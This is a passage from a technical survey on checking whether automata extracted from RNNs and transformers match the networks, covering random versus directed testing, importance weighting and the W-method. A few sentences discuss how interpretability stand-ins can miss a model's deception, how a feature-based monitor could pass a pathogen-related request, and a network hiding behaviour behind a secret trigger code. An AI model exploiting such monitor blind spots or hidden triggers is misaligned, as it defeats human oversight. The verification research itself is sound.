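Tests on artificial targets suggest that the detector works as intended. Fifteen targets were grammars of this kind, and they accepted none of the 24,228 ill-formed strings the learner queried. Another target accepted every string. The first learner still returned a three-rule grammar for it, but the detector recorded an acceptance on all 684 ill-formed queries. A further target accepted balanced words with or without an extra closing bracket in front. The detector recorded 134 acceptances in 708 queries for this target, and all the accepted strings had too many closing brackets.

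Da Silva and Yovine also tried a causal transformer from the same source, in which each position can use only earlier symbols. It rejected every non-empty word in their sample. If it also rejects every word of length 20, the explanation that it learnt balanced brackets would agree with it on 98.40% of uniformly random words of that length. This is the opening example in reverse, with the balanced grammar as the wrong explanation.

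### Words near the boundary

A sample can contain many accepted and rejected words and still miss a wrong explanation's errors. Suppose a network accepts balanced words and also words that would become balanced if one bracket were replaced, but the candidate explanation is that it accepts only balanced words. At length 20, the explanation is wrong on 8.0% of uniformly random words, so a sample of 299 will contain about 24 counterexamples. At length 200, it is wrong on only 0.33%, and a sample of 299 has about a 37% chance of containing no counterexamples. But if the verifier takes balanced words and replaces one random bracket in each, every resulting word is a counterexample.

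*MLRegTest* makes this comparison for 1,800 regular languages. Half the words in each test set are accepted, so rejecting every word would score only 50%. In the random sets, the accepted and rejected words are unrelated. The adversarial sets consist of pairs of words, one accepted and one rejected, that differ by a single inserted, deleted or replaced symbol. A network that gave the same answer to both words in every pair would also score 50%.

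| Word length | Average accuracy on random words | Average accuracy on near-boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 | 88.8% | 73.4% |

On the shorter words, the average error rate was 5.6% for random words and 21.9% for near-boundary ones. These averages come from 21,600 trained networks, including three types of RNN and a transformer. For most kinds of language, near-boundary words reduced accuracy more than longer words did. One exception was languages defined by counting symbols modulo a prime number, such as the language of all words with an even number of a's. For these, long random words were harder than short near-boundary ones.

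The benchmark compares networks with the languages they were trained on, not with extracted explanations. Its accuracy figures are therefore agreement rates for one common explanation, that a network has learnt exactly the language its trainer intended. On average, this explanation agrees with the network on about 94% of short random words, but only about 78% of near-boundary words. The rate might fall less for an automaton extracted from the network, since the automaton could reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

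Training on near-boundary words doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Butoi and colleagues included such words in their training data, then tested a transformer on 50 rejected words for each of two languages. One language was repetitions of 01, and the other was balanced strings with two kinds of bracket nested up to three deep. For both languages, the transformer did worst on words one or two edits from an accepted word. Their RNN and LSTM made almost no errors on these languages, so the problem depends on the architecture as well as the words.

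Another of their languages shows how rare the difficult words can be. Each word lists left, right and stay moves around a circle of five positions, then gives the final position as a digit. The best RNN, LSTM and transformer all reached 93% accuracy. The hardest cases for these networks were words in the right format with the wrong final digit, and neither larger models nor more training data solved this. The alphabet has three moves and five digits, so only about one in 200 million uniform words of length 20 has the right format. A verifier who drew uniform words would almost never test whether the network can work out the final position.

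### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

The same problem arises when researchers simplify a network to make it easier to understand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the kind of each closing bracket, and they scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

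They then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the opening bracket that still needs closing. One method kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where the model attends. Another grouped these vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, much as Omlin and Giles replaced an RNN's hidden states with a finite number of cells. A third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket.

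With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified model with eight dimensions got some brackets wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

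The third method produced the opposite error. Its simplified model matched the original transformer on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It is still a wrong explanation, because someone who relied on it would expect the transformer to handle deep nesting better than it does.

The first two methods diverge from the original network partly because they use data. Friedman and colleagues calculated the dimensions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. Their analysis suggests that the simplified vectors preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer detail that the original needs for unfamiliar strings. Using more varied strings might help, but it can't fully solve the problem, because the third method uses no data and also diverged.

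Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that need precise copying or matching, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the next bracket is often predictable from the surrounding code.

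These simplified models are networks, not automata, but later work has found similar failures in tools that people use to explain large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs one layer's activations from a few active features, each of which people try to label with a meaning. A transcoder reconstructs the output of one of the model's components from that component's input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that such a stand-in may have features that the original model lacks, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. The original model may therefore be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the stand-in.

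In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the inputs change, for example from one language to another. A layer's activations vary mostly along certain directions, and the stand-in learns features for the directions that matter in its training data. New inputs can make the model use other directions, which the stand-in represents badly. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a stand-in aligned with its training data, this mismatch grows at most in proportion to a measure of how much the activations have changed.

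They also propose a repair that adjusts the features' directions using activations from the new inputs. In their tests, it matched or outperformed retraining the stand-in. But it needs a sample of the new inputs, so, like the ratio rule for random words, it only works for a change that someone has anticipated.

Small changes to a sentence can alter the explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. They tested nine combinations of language model and stand-in, from five model families. Averaged over the layers, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the combination, but only about 5 to 14 did when another model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, features related to workplace culture replaced features related to growing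 a pathogen, so a person checking requests by their features would have let a dangerous request through.

Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next word in 21% of cases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model does. Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the stand-ins' reconstructions could differ from GPT-2's own activations when words were replaced with synonyms. Both the largest difference they found and the upper bound they proved increased in later layers, so the stand-ins themselves became less accurate there.

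## Do directed searches find disagreements that random words miss?

They often do. In several experiments, a directed search refuted an explanation within seconds, after thousands of random words had failed to. Because these searches don't sample words at random, a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

### Mapping the hidden states

If two words lead an RNN to exactly the same hidden state, the network gives the same output for both after any suffix. Weiss and colleagues use this to compare an RNN with a candidate DFA. Like Omlin and Giles, they divide the space of hidden states into cells and treat each cell as one state. But they start with a single cell instead of a fixed grid, and split it only when the network's outputs show that a split is necessary.

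1. The search explores words in order of length, follows each one through the network and the DFA, and records which DFA state goes with which cell. It extends only one word per cell, so a coarse map keeps the exploration short.
2. If the network and the DFA give different outputs on a word, that word is a counterexample.
3. If one cell goes with two different DFA states, the map and the DFA contradict each other. L* always proposes a DFA without redundant states, so some suffix leads one of the two states to accept and the other to reject. The search adds this suffix to both words that reached the cell and runs the network on the results.
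4. If the DFA is wrong about either result, the search returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise the network really does treat the two words differently, so the search splits the cell between their hidden states and starts again.
5. If the search explores every cell without a contradiction, it accepts the DFA.

In the four-state DFA for words without 000, for example, the empty word and 0 lead to different states, Z0 and Z1, but the search starts with both words in a single cell. The suffix 00 separates these states, because the DFA accepts 00 and rejects 000. If the network does the same, the search splits the cell. If the network has instead learnt to reject only words with four 0s in a row, it accepts 000, and the search has found a counterexample almost immediately.

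A coarse map can also end the search too soon. If the candidate is the one-state DFA that accepts everything, no cell can be matched to two DFA states. The search tries the empty word, 0 and 1, finds no contradiction and accepts the candidate. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected word, such as 1 and 000, for the search to try on every candidate. They also make the first split cut the space along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 cells, while each later split adds only one.

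Every counterexample from this search is real, because the search confirms it on the network. When the search accepts a DFA, that is much weaker evidence that the DFA matches the network. Weiss and colleagues point out that the DFA can match the map without matching the network, and in one of their experiments the search accepted a two-state DFA that described its network poorly.

### Bracket and email networks

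In 2018, Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on two RNNs trained on balanced brackets. The alphabet consisted of the two brackets and the letters a to z, and the letters could appear anywhere in a word. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training words correctly. Each L* extraction had a limit of 400 seconds, and the random version tested up to 1,000 words of each length, starting with the shortest.

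| Network | Source of counterexamples | DFA's agreement with the network on training words | Deepest nesting the DFA handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden-state search | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random words | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden-state search | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random words | 94.19% | 3 |

On the GRU, a type of RNN similar to the LSTM, random sampling found two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The hidden-state search found ten, taking at most 11 seconds for each. They included an unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepted.

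Random sampling stalled because deeply nested words are rare. At length ten, about one uniformly random word in 4,500 is balanced and nested at least two deep, and about one in three million is balanced and nested at least three deep. A sampler that drew only balanced words would have reached greater depths easily, so the comparison shows that the hidden-state search has an advantage over uniform sampling, but not over every random test. However, designing such a sampler requires guessing that brackets matter, and the hidden-state search works without that guess.

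Weiss and colleagues' email network, an LSTM that had made no errors in training or testing, is a harder case. The directed search found each of seven counterexamples to the DFAs that L* proposed in 1.6 to 8 seconds. Three of them were also mistakes by the network, which accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net. In 400 seconds, random sampling found nothing beyond the example that Weiss and colleagues had supplied, which is unsurprising because only about one uniformly random word in two million ends in .net.

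Random changes to valid addresses might not have worked much better. Weiss and colleagues made rejected words for the test set this way, by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters, and the network classified every test word correctly.

The search did not lead to a usable explanation of this network. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state DFA whose accuracy on the training words was close to that of random guessing, and the next revision ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learnt.

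### Best-first search

A* is a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and a verifier can use it to look for short counterexamples. The search keeps a list of words it might extend. For each one, it adds the word's length to an estimate of how many more symbols it would take to reach a disagreement. It then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the word with the lowest total off the list.
2. It extends the word by each symbol of the alphabet and runs the network and the candidate on every extension. If their outputs differ, it stops and returns the extension.
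3. Otherwise, it estimates the remaining distance for each extension from the network's new hidden state and adds the extensions to the list.

Suppose the network rejects words that contain twenty 0s in a row, and the candidate accepts everything. A perfect estimate starts at 20, falls by one with every 0 and returns to 20 after a 1. The total is then 1 + 19 = 20 for the word 0 and 1 + 20 = 21 for the word 1, so the search extends 0. Continuing this way, it reaches the counterexample after testing at most 41 words. Among uniformly random words of length 20, one in 1,048,576 is a counterexample.

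The search's success depends on its estimate of the distance to a counterexample. If the hidden state doesn't reflect the count until the last 0, the estimate can't guide the search, which then has to try almost every short word. A* also guarantees a shortest counterexample only if the estimate never exceeds the true distance, which is hard to prove for a neural network.

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues combine A* search with random sampling in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). Their method extracts grammars for nested languages, and they report good preliminary results on RNNs from earlier papers. Da Silva and Yovine replaced this search with random trees, but they don't report how many counterexamples they miss as a result.

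Both kinds of search are hard to transfer to transformers. An RNN compresses the word so far into one fixed-size vector, so it makes sense to merge words with similar vectors. A transformer can attend to every earlier symbol, so two words with similar final vectors may lead to different outputs once more symbols follow. In a bidirectional transformer, even the vectors for earlier symbols change when symbols are added. Adriaensen and Maene's automata show that the transfer is possible, but only by assuming that one layer's activations can serve as states. A best-first search could also use the transformer's numerical acceptance score as its guide, if the verifier has access to one.

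### Steering through the candidate explanation

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, propose a search that needs only the network's outputs. It takes its directions from the candidate DFA. In the version called random-W, each test word has three parts:

1. a short word that leads to a chosen state of the DFA
2. some random symbols
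3. a suffix from a set that can tell all the DFA's states apart.

The search builds the same number of test words for every state, including states that random words rarely reach. For the DFA that accepts words without 000, the words leading to the four states are the empty word, 0, 00 and 000. The empty suffix, 0 and 00 are enough to distinguish the states. From Z0 the DFA accepts after all three suffixes, from Z1 it rejects only after 00, from Z2 it rejects after 0 and 00, and from Dead it always rejects.

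The suffix exposes differences that don't immediately show up in the output. For example, a network might correctly accept 11111 but then behave as though it had already read a 0. Its output matches the DFA's on 11111 but differs on 1111100, which the DFA accepts and the network rejects. With two symbols, a random ending would often be 00 anyway. With 28 symbols, a particular two-symbol ending comes up on average once in 784 tries, whereas random-W draws the ending from a short list.

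*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that replacing the random part with every possible word up to some length gives the W-method, whose test set is complete under an assumed limit on the number of states.

Another version concentrates on symbols that change the DFA's state. In the bracket language, 26 of the 28 symbols are letters that leave the state unchanged, so 20 uniformly random symbols include between one and two brackets on average. If the search picks a state-changing symbol 80% of the time, 20 symbols include an average of 16 brackets. This version suits the bracket language particularly well, and Muškardin and colleagues designed it knowing the language's structure.

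### Three ways of testing the same networks

Muškardin's thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), gives detailed results for the Tomita grammars, seven small benchmark languages. The RNNs had two layers of 50 nodes and reached 100% accuracy on their training and validation data. L* then extracted a DFA from each network within 500 seconds, using Weiss and colleagues' search, random words on Angluin's schedule, or random-W. The table shows how many states the final DFAs had.

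| Language the network was trained on | Correct DFA | Hidden-state search | Random words | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| No 000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
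| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Random-W found mistakes by the network for every language except "no 000", where all three methods returned the correct DFA. The hidden-state search had consistently beaten random words in Weiss and colleagues' own tests, but it did not do so here. For the first two networks, it missed mistakes that random words found. For the last language, it returned a DFA with two states although the language needs five, so either the search stopped much too early or the figure is a misprint.

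Muškardin measures accuracy by the number of states, since each counterexample forces L* to add states. But the largest DFA may not agree with the network most often. Weiss and colleagues' 134-state DFA had incorporated seven real counterexamples and was still nearly useless on the training words. The table does show that most of the smaller DFAs are not exactly equivalent to their networks.

In a further experiment on the third language, Muškardin counted the test words needed to refute each DFA. Random testing needed 33,929 words to refute the correct five-state DFA, and random-W needed 1,428. With the epsilon of 0.001 and delta of 0.01 used in the thesis's bracket experiment, Angluin's third check takes only 6,685 words, so it would have ended long before random testing found that counterexample.

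The gap between random testing and random-W widened after the first mistake. Random testing needed 20,143 and 30,111 words for its next two counterexamples, then found no more and returned a DFA with 46 states. Random-W needed between 4 and 124 words for each of its next six counterexamples. After L* adds states for the part of the network's behaviour that contains a mistake, random-W starts new tests from those states, and other mistakes tend to be nearby.

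The bracket experiment gave similar results. Random testing drew lengths uniformly from 4 to 20 and found counterexamples after 8 and 2,163 words, then found none for the resulting DFA. Random-W refuted that DFA after 15 words and took between 61 and 354 words to find each of the next five counterexamples. The version that favours changes of state never needed more than 14 words to find one. The hidden-state search did no better than random testing. It also stopped after two counterexamples, and both versions of model-guided testing refuted its DFA within five seconds.

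The random check's guarantee still held. The first counterexample that random-W found was a balanced word nested three deep, and only about one in 170,000 words from the sampling distribution is balanced and nested at least that deep. Such words can add at most 0.0006% to the disagreement rate, far below the tolerance of 0.1%. Directed searches are useful because a verifier may care about these words even though the sampling distribution almost never produces them.

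Random testing can also do better than directed search. In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' main experiment, it found violations of more specifications than their property-directed search did.

### The winning entry in TAYSIR

The networks in the 2023 TAYSIR competition included both RNNs and transformers. Forty teams registered and seven submitted solutions. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which combined L* or a similar learner with model-guided testing. Because the method treats the network as a black box, it needed no changes to run on transformers.

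For one of the eleven yes-or-no classifiers, the team extracted an 18-state DFA without much testing. Its reported error rate on the organisers' hidden test set was 0.0002%, or one word in 500,000. A stronger search still found many counterexamples, and correcting the DFA to handle them made it much larger. Muškardin and colleagues think the network was trained on a regular language and failed to generalise to all words.

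The 18-state DFA was a good choice for the competition, which rewarded simplicity and accuracy on the hidden test set. It would be a poor choice for finding inputs that make the network misbehave, because it leaves those inputs out. A reader couldn't tell from the low error rate that many such inputs exist, because they are so rare in the test set.

Other networks showed the same trade-off. An 8-state DFA was 100% accurate for one network, but stronger testing produced a DFA with 10 states. For a network that may follow a nested language, a 200-state DFA had an error of 0.12%. A 7,708-state DFA fit every word in the known validation set, but the error on the hidden test set only fell to 0.075%. For another network, L* kept finding counterexamples, but the DFA became no more accurate, no matter when the team stopped L*.

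### When the search finds nothing

Finding no disagreement in a random sample of 299 words supports a claim about the whole distribution they were drawn from, but finding none in a directed search doesn't, even after 299,000 words, because the search doesn't draw its words independently from a fixed distribution. The search may have found nothing because the explanation is right, because the map of hidden states was too coarse, or because time ran out. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite test set, someone can construct a machine that passes every test and still differs from the candidate.

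The share of tested words that are counterexamples is no more informative, because a good search mostly tests words from regions where disagreements are common. That is why the acceptance rates from da Silva and Yovine's two learners differed so much for the same bracket transformer.

Muškardin similarly notes that random-W's test words depend on the current DFA, so their distribution changes with every revision and Angluin's guarantee doesn't apply directly. But for a fixed DFA, random-W can draw its words from a fixed distribution if it picks the state at random each time. A verifier who can calculate that distribution can still estimate the disagreement rate.

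### Recovering a rate with importance weights

Let P be the distribution of interest and Q the distribution the search draws from. The verifier draws n words from Q and gives each word w the weight P(w)/Q(w). The estimated disagreement rate under P is the total weight of the words on which the network and the explanation disagree, divided by n. If Q draws some word ten times as often as P does, each appearance of that word has weight 1/10. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every counterexample that P can.

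The earlier bracket example shows the effect. The network accepts exactly the balanced words, and the candidate accepts only those nested at most two deep. P is uniform over all words of 20 brackets. To sample from Q, the verifier tosses a coin and draws a random word either from the balanced words or from all words. A balanced word then has weight 0.0315 and an unbalanced word has weight 2.

In 1,000 draws from Q, the network and the explanation disagree on about 493 words, all of them balanced. This raw share of 49% is far above the true rate. The weighted estimate is 493 × 0.0315/1,000, or 1.55%, which matches it. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for 1,000 uniform words, so uniform sampling would need about 60 times as many words for the same precision.

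That precision is slightly overstated because it assumes that unbalanced words produce no disagreements. The sample contains only about 492 unbalanced words, and even if none of them produces a disagreement, their true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.75%. Allowing for this raises the 95% upper bound on the overall rate to about 2.3%, almost the same as the 2.4% bound from a uniform sample of 1,000 words with 16 disagreements. The directed half of the sample measures the known kind of error very accurately and supplies hundreds of examples to study, but it does little to rule out other kinds.

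For random-W, the verifier has to add up the probabilities of all the ways of building a word. Suppose random-W uses the DFA for words without 000 and uniformly picks one of the four states, two random symbols and one of the three suffixes. It can build 0010 as 0 + 01 + 0 or as 00 + 10 + the empty suffix. Each way has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/48, so Q(0010) is 1/24. If P is uniform over words of length four, the weight of 0010 is (1/16)/(1/24) = 1.5.

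This version of random-W can never build eight of the 16 words of length four, including 1111. If 1111 were the only counterexample, the estimate would always be zero. Mixing in words drawn from P solves the problem. If half the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 2.

Weighting cannot correct for how the hidden-state search or A* chooses words. Once the network and the candidate are fixed, these searches normally try the same words every time, so there is no sampling probability to divide by.

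### Running both

A verifier can get the benefits of both methods by running a directed search first and then testing on a random sample. Each counterexample from the search goes to L*, which revises the explanation. When the search finds no more counterexamples or runs out of time, the verifier freezes the explanation and tests it on new random words from a distribution chosen in advance.

The search doesn't use up any of delta, because it can only reject an explanation and never pass one. Running it first can therefore reduce the number of random words needed. On Angluin's schedule with epsilon and delta at 0.005, the tenth random check needs 2,446 words. If a directed search has already caught the first nine bad versions, the tenth version gets the first random check, which needs only 1,199.

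The amount of extra testing can also be small. In Muškardin's bracket experiment, random-W never needed more than 354 words to refute the DFA, about 5% of the 6,685 that Angluin's schedule sets for the third random check.

The verifier should keep the words from the directed search separate from the random sample. Including them would make the sample look larger than it is, and counting the counterexamples among them would distort the disagreement rate. If the verifier keeps a simple explanation despite known counterexamples, as with the 18-state DFA, the report on it should give the bound from the random sample and list those counterexamples.

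## When can a finite set of words prove exact agreement?

A finite set of words can prove exact agreement only if the verifier already knows something about the network, such as a limit on its number of states. Some finite sets are then complete, which means any explanation that agrees with the network on every word in the set agrees with it on all words.

### Why testing alone cannot prove it

Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest word in a finite test set has length N, a machine can behave as specified for the first N symbols and differently after that. Such a machine passes every test but is still wrong. Even one untested word is enough for an error to go undetected, because a function that reverses the explanation's answer only on that word also passes every test.

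Limiting the length of the words makes proof possible, but it takes a very large number of tests. There are 4,194,304 binary words of length 22, and if the verifier tests all but one of them, the network may still disagree with the explanation on the last one. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a black-box verifier that never passes a wrong explanation needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of words. Choosing words at random doesn't avoid this, because a verifier that tests a random half of them will miss a single counterexample half the time.

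PAC guarantees require fewer test words because they tolerate some disagreement. To prove exact agreement from fewer words, the verifier must assume something about which functions the network can compute. Without such an assumption, the verifier can't rule out networks that differ from the explanation on a few arbitrary words.

### What a limit on the number of states buys

Suppose the explanation is a DFA with n states, and the network behaves like an unknown DFA with at most m states. If they are not equivalent, they disagree on some word of length at most n + m − 2.

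The proof pools the states of both DFAs and uses partition refinement to sort them into smaller and smaller groups. A word separates two states if reading it from one ends in acceptance and reading it from the other ends in rejection.

1. Divide the pool into accepting and rejecting states, which the empty word separates. If there is only one group, both DFAs accept everything or both reject everything, so they are equivalent.
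2. Split a group whenever some symbol leads two of its members into different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when no word of length k or less separates them.
3. Stop when a round splits nothing. Further rounds would split nothing either, because each round depends only on the groups it starts with.

The pool starts with at least two groups and can never have more than n + m. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, so at most n + m − 2 rounds can split any. If the two start states are still in the same group at the end, no word separates them and the DFAs are equivalent. Otherwise, a word of length at most n + m − 2 separates them.

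For some pairs of DFAs, the shortest counterexample is as long as the bound. If the explanation is the one-state DFA that accepts everything and the network accepts exactly the words without 000, then n is 1, m is 4 and the bound is 3. The shortest counterexample is 000.

Suppose the explanation has five states, the network has at most eight, and the alphabet has two symbols. The bound is 11, and there are 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 words of length 11 or less, including the empty word. If the network and the explanation agree on all of them, they agree on every word. This conclusion involves no epsilon, delta or sampling distribution. The check would take less than a second and a half at roughly 3,100 words a second, the average speed of random testing in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' main experiment.

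Larger alphabets make this impractical. Weiss and colleagues' bracket networks use 28 symbols, which gives about 8.6 quadrillion words of length 11 or less.

The verifier needs so many words only because the network's states are hidden. If the transition tables of both DFAs were available, a model checker would visit at most 5 × 8 = 40 pairs of states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that checking two DFAs for equivalence takes polynomial time. For nondeterministic automata, which can have several transitions for the same symbol, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

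### The W-method

The verifier can prove the same thing with far fewer words by using the W-method, which relies on the structure of the explanation. Vasilevskii published the method in 1973 and Chow did so independently in 1978. In the version given in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024), the verifier tests every word made of a prefix from a set P, a middle part of up to k + 1 symbols and a suffix from a set W. P contains the empty word and a word leading to each state of the explanation. W can tell all those states apart, and k, which equals m − n, is the number of extra states the network may have. Muškardin and colleagues' random-W draws words of a similar form at random instead of testing them all.

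For the DFA that accepts words without 000, P contains the empty word, 0, 00 and 000, and W contains the empty suffix, 0 and 00. If the network has no extra states, these sets give 19 different test words. Testing every word up to length n + m − 2 = 6 would take 127 tests.

Suppose the network and the explanation agree on all the test words. The words in P must lead the network to n different states, because the suffixes in W give different results after each of them. The network has at most k other states. Extending the words in P one symbol at a time reaches at least one new state at each step until none remain, so words from P followed by at most k symbols reach every state of the network. Each of these states matches exactly one state of the explanation on the suffixes in W. Adding one more symbol tests every transition and shows that matching states always lead to matching states. The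 network and the explanation therefore agree on words of any length.

A five-state explanation needs five words in P and at most four suffixes in W. With three extra states and two symbols, there are 31 possible middle parts, so the W-method uses at most 5 × 31 × 4 = 620 words. The table shows how this number grows.

| Extra states allowed | All words up to length n + m − 2 | W-method (at most) |
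|---|---|---|
| 0 | 511 | 60 |
| 3 | 4,095 | 620 |
| 10 | 524,287 | 81,900 |
| 20 | 536,870,911 | 83,886,060 |

The reduction is much larger with more symbols. For 28 symbols and three extra states, the W-method needs at most 12.7 million words instead of 8.6 quadrillion.

Each extra state still multiplies the size of the test set by roughly the number of symbols. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case total length that grows with the cube of n and exponentially with the number of extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and says the step that causes the exponential growth is unavoidable.

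For example, suppose the explanation accepts every word, and the network accepts every word except those that begin with a secret code of 20 binary symbols. Such a network needs only 22 states: 20 to track progress through the code, one for after the code and one for after a wrong symbol. A test word reveals the disagreement only if it begins with the code. There are 1,048,576 possible codes and each word begins with at most one of them, so the verifier has to test at least that many words to prove exact agreement.

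### Weaker assumptions for the same test set

Vaandrager and Melse argue that a tester usually cannot justify a small limit on the number of states in a black box. For example, adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double the number of extra states. They assume instead that every state of the black box can be reached by a word from P followed by at most k arbitrary symbols. The proof above uses the limit on extra states only to establish this property, so the W-method's test set is also complete under the weaker assumption.

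With a five-state explanation, two symbols and k = 3, the network can then have up to 47 states instead of eight, and 620 words are still enough. If the explanation passes, then whatever the network's size, either the explanation is exact or the network has a state that takes more than three symbols to reach from every state that the words in P lead to. A combination lock with a long code has such a state.

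Kruger and colleagues reduce the test set by using only some of the symbols in most of the middle part. Their toy example is a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which seem to have no effect. Leaving those two out of the middle part reduces the test set from 112 words to 12. The smaller set is complete only if the omitted inputs aren't needed to reach new states. For a bracket network, a verifier might leave out the letters a to z, but the test could then miss a network that changes its behaviour after a certain series of letters. Kruger and colleagues therefore combine several restricted test sets and favour those that have already produced counterexamples.

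### How many states does a network have?

Every recurrent network on a real computer has a finite number of states. A layer of 50 units that stores each value in 32 bits has 1,600 bits, and therefore at most 2^1600 states, or about 4 × 10^481. If the network always computes the same next state from the same state and symbol, it is a DFA and the theorem applies in principle. For a five-state explanation, the length bound is 2^1600 + 3, but nobody could run the network on even one word that long.

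The network may behave like a much smaller DFA, because many of its hidden states can be equivalent. For example, a network that has learnt to reject exactly the words containing 000 behaves like a four-state DFA. But membership queries can only show that a network has at least a certain number of states. L* adds a state when the network's outputs separate it from all the others, so if L* proposes a DFA with 100 states, the network must have at least 100.

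L* reached 15,084 states on one of Muškardin's networks, although the network was trained on a language that needs only three. A verifier who assumed at most eight states because the language is simple would have set the limit too low by a factor of nearly 1,900.

A verifier with access to the hidden states could try to list them all, starting from the initial state and adding each state's successor for each symbol until no new states appeared. A complete list would give an exact DFA for the network. However, Weiss and colleagues' fixed-grid extraction often passed 60,000 states without finishing, which suggests that the verifier is unlikely to complete the list for networks of practical size. Each grid cell the extraction reached contained at least one hidden state, so a list of exact states would have been at least as long.

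### When no algorithm can compare them

If a network can use numbers of unlimited precision, exact agreement may be impossible to decide. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies recurrent networks that assign a weight to every word. These networks have one hidden layer, rational parameters, exact arithmetic and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every deterministic probabilistic automaton, whether the two assign the same weight to every word.

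The proof relies on an earlier construction in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer, by storing its memory in the digits of a few hidden values. One neuron stays at zero until the simulated machine halts. The automaton has one state, reads a one-symbol alphabet, and gives a word of length n the weight 1/2^(n+1). The network gives the same weights as the automaton unless the neuron switches on. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

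No algorithm can compute a distance between the automaton and the network either, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent. Some networks accept a word if its weight reaches some threshold, and no algorithm can decide whether such a network and a DFA accept any word in common. The DFA in the proof accepts every word, so no algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts any word at all. Even the explanation "reject everything" therefore cannot be checked in general.

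Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered easier versions of the problem:

| Question | Type of network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights match on all words up to length m? | One hidden layer, ReLU, exact arithmetic | EXP-hard, so any general algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case |
| Does any word's weight differ by more than c? | Weights form a probability distribution, any computable activation function | Decidable |
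| Does any word up to length N have a weight that differs by more than c? | Weights form a probability distribution, any computable activation function | NP-hard |

The EXP-hardness proof again uses a single symbol, so there are only m + 1 words to compare. The problem is hard because m can be enormous even when written in a few digits. The second question is decidable because the algorithm can go through the words until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both the network and the automaton. No remaining word can then have a probability above c under either.

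In their NP-hardness proof, Marzouk and de la Higuera used a network whose output probabilities never depend on the symbols it has read. The hardness comes entirely from the probabilistic automaton, which encodes a logic puzzle. Each of the network's values fits in two bits, so the result also holds for finite-precision networks. They argue that it extends to LSTMs and GRUs as well.

The undecidability results don't apply to a trained network running on an ordinary computer, because its precision is limited. The NP-hardness result can apply, but it concerns the worst case over all automata and networks. A particular trained network might be easy to compare with a particular automaton, but none of these theorems shows how to recognise such a case.

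### Length bounds for other kinds of explanation

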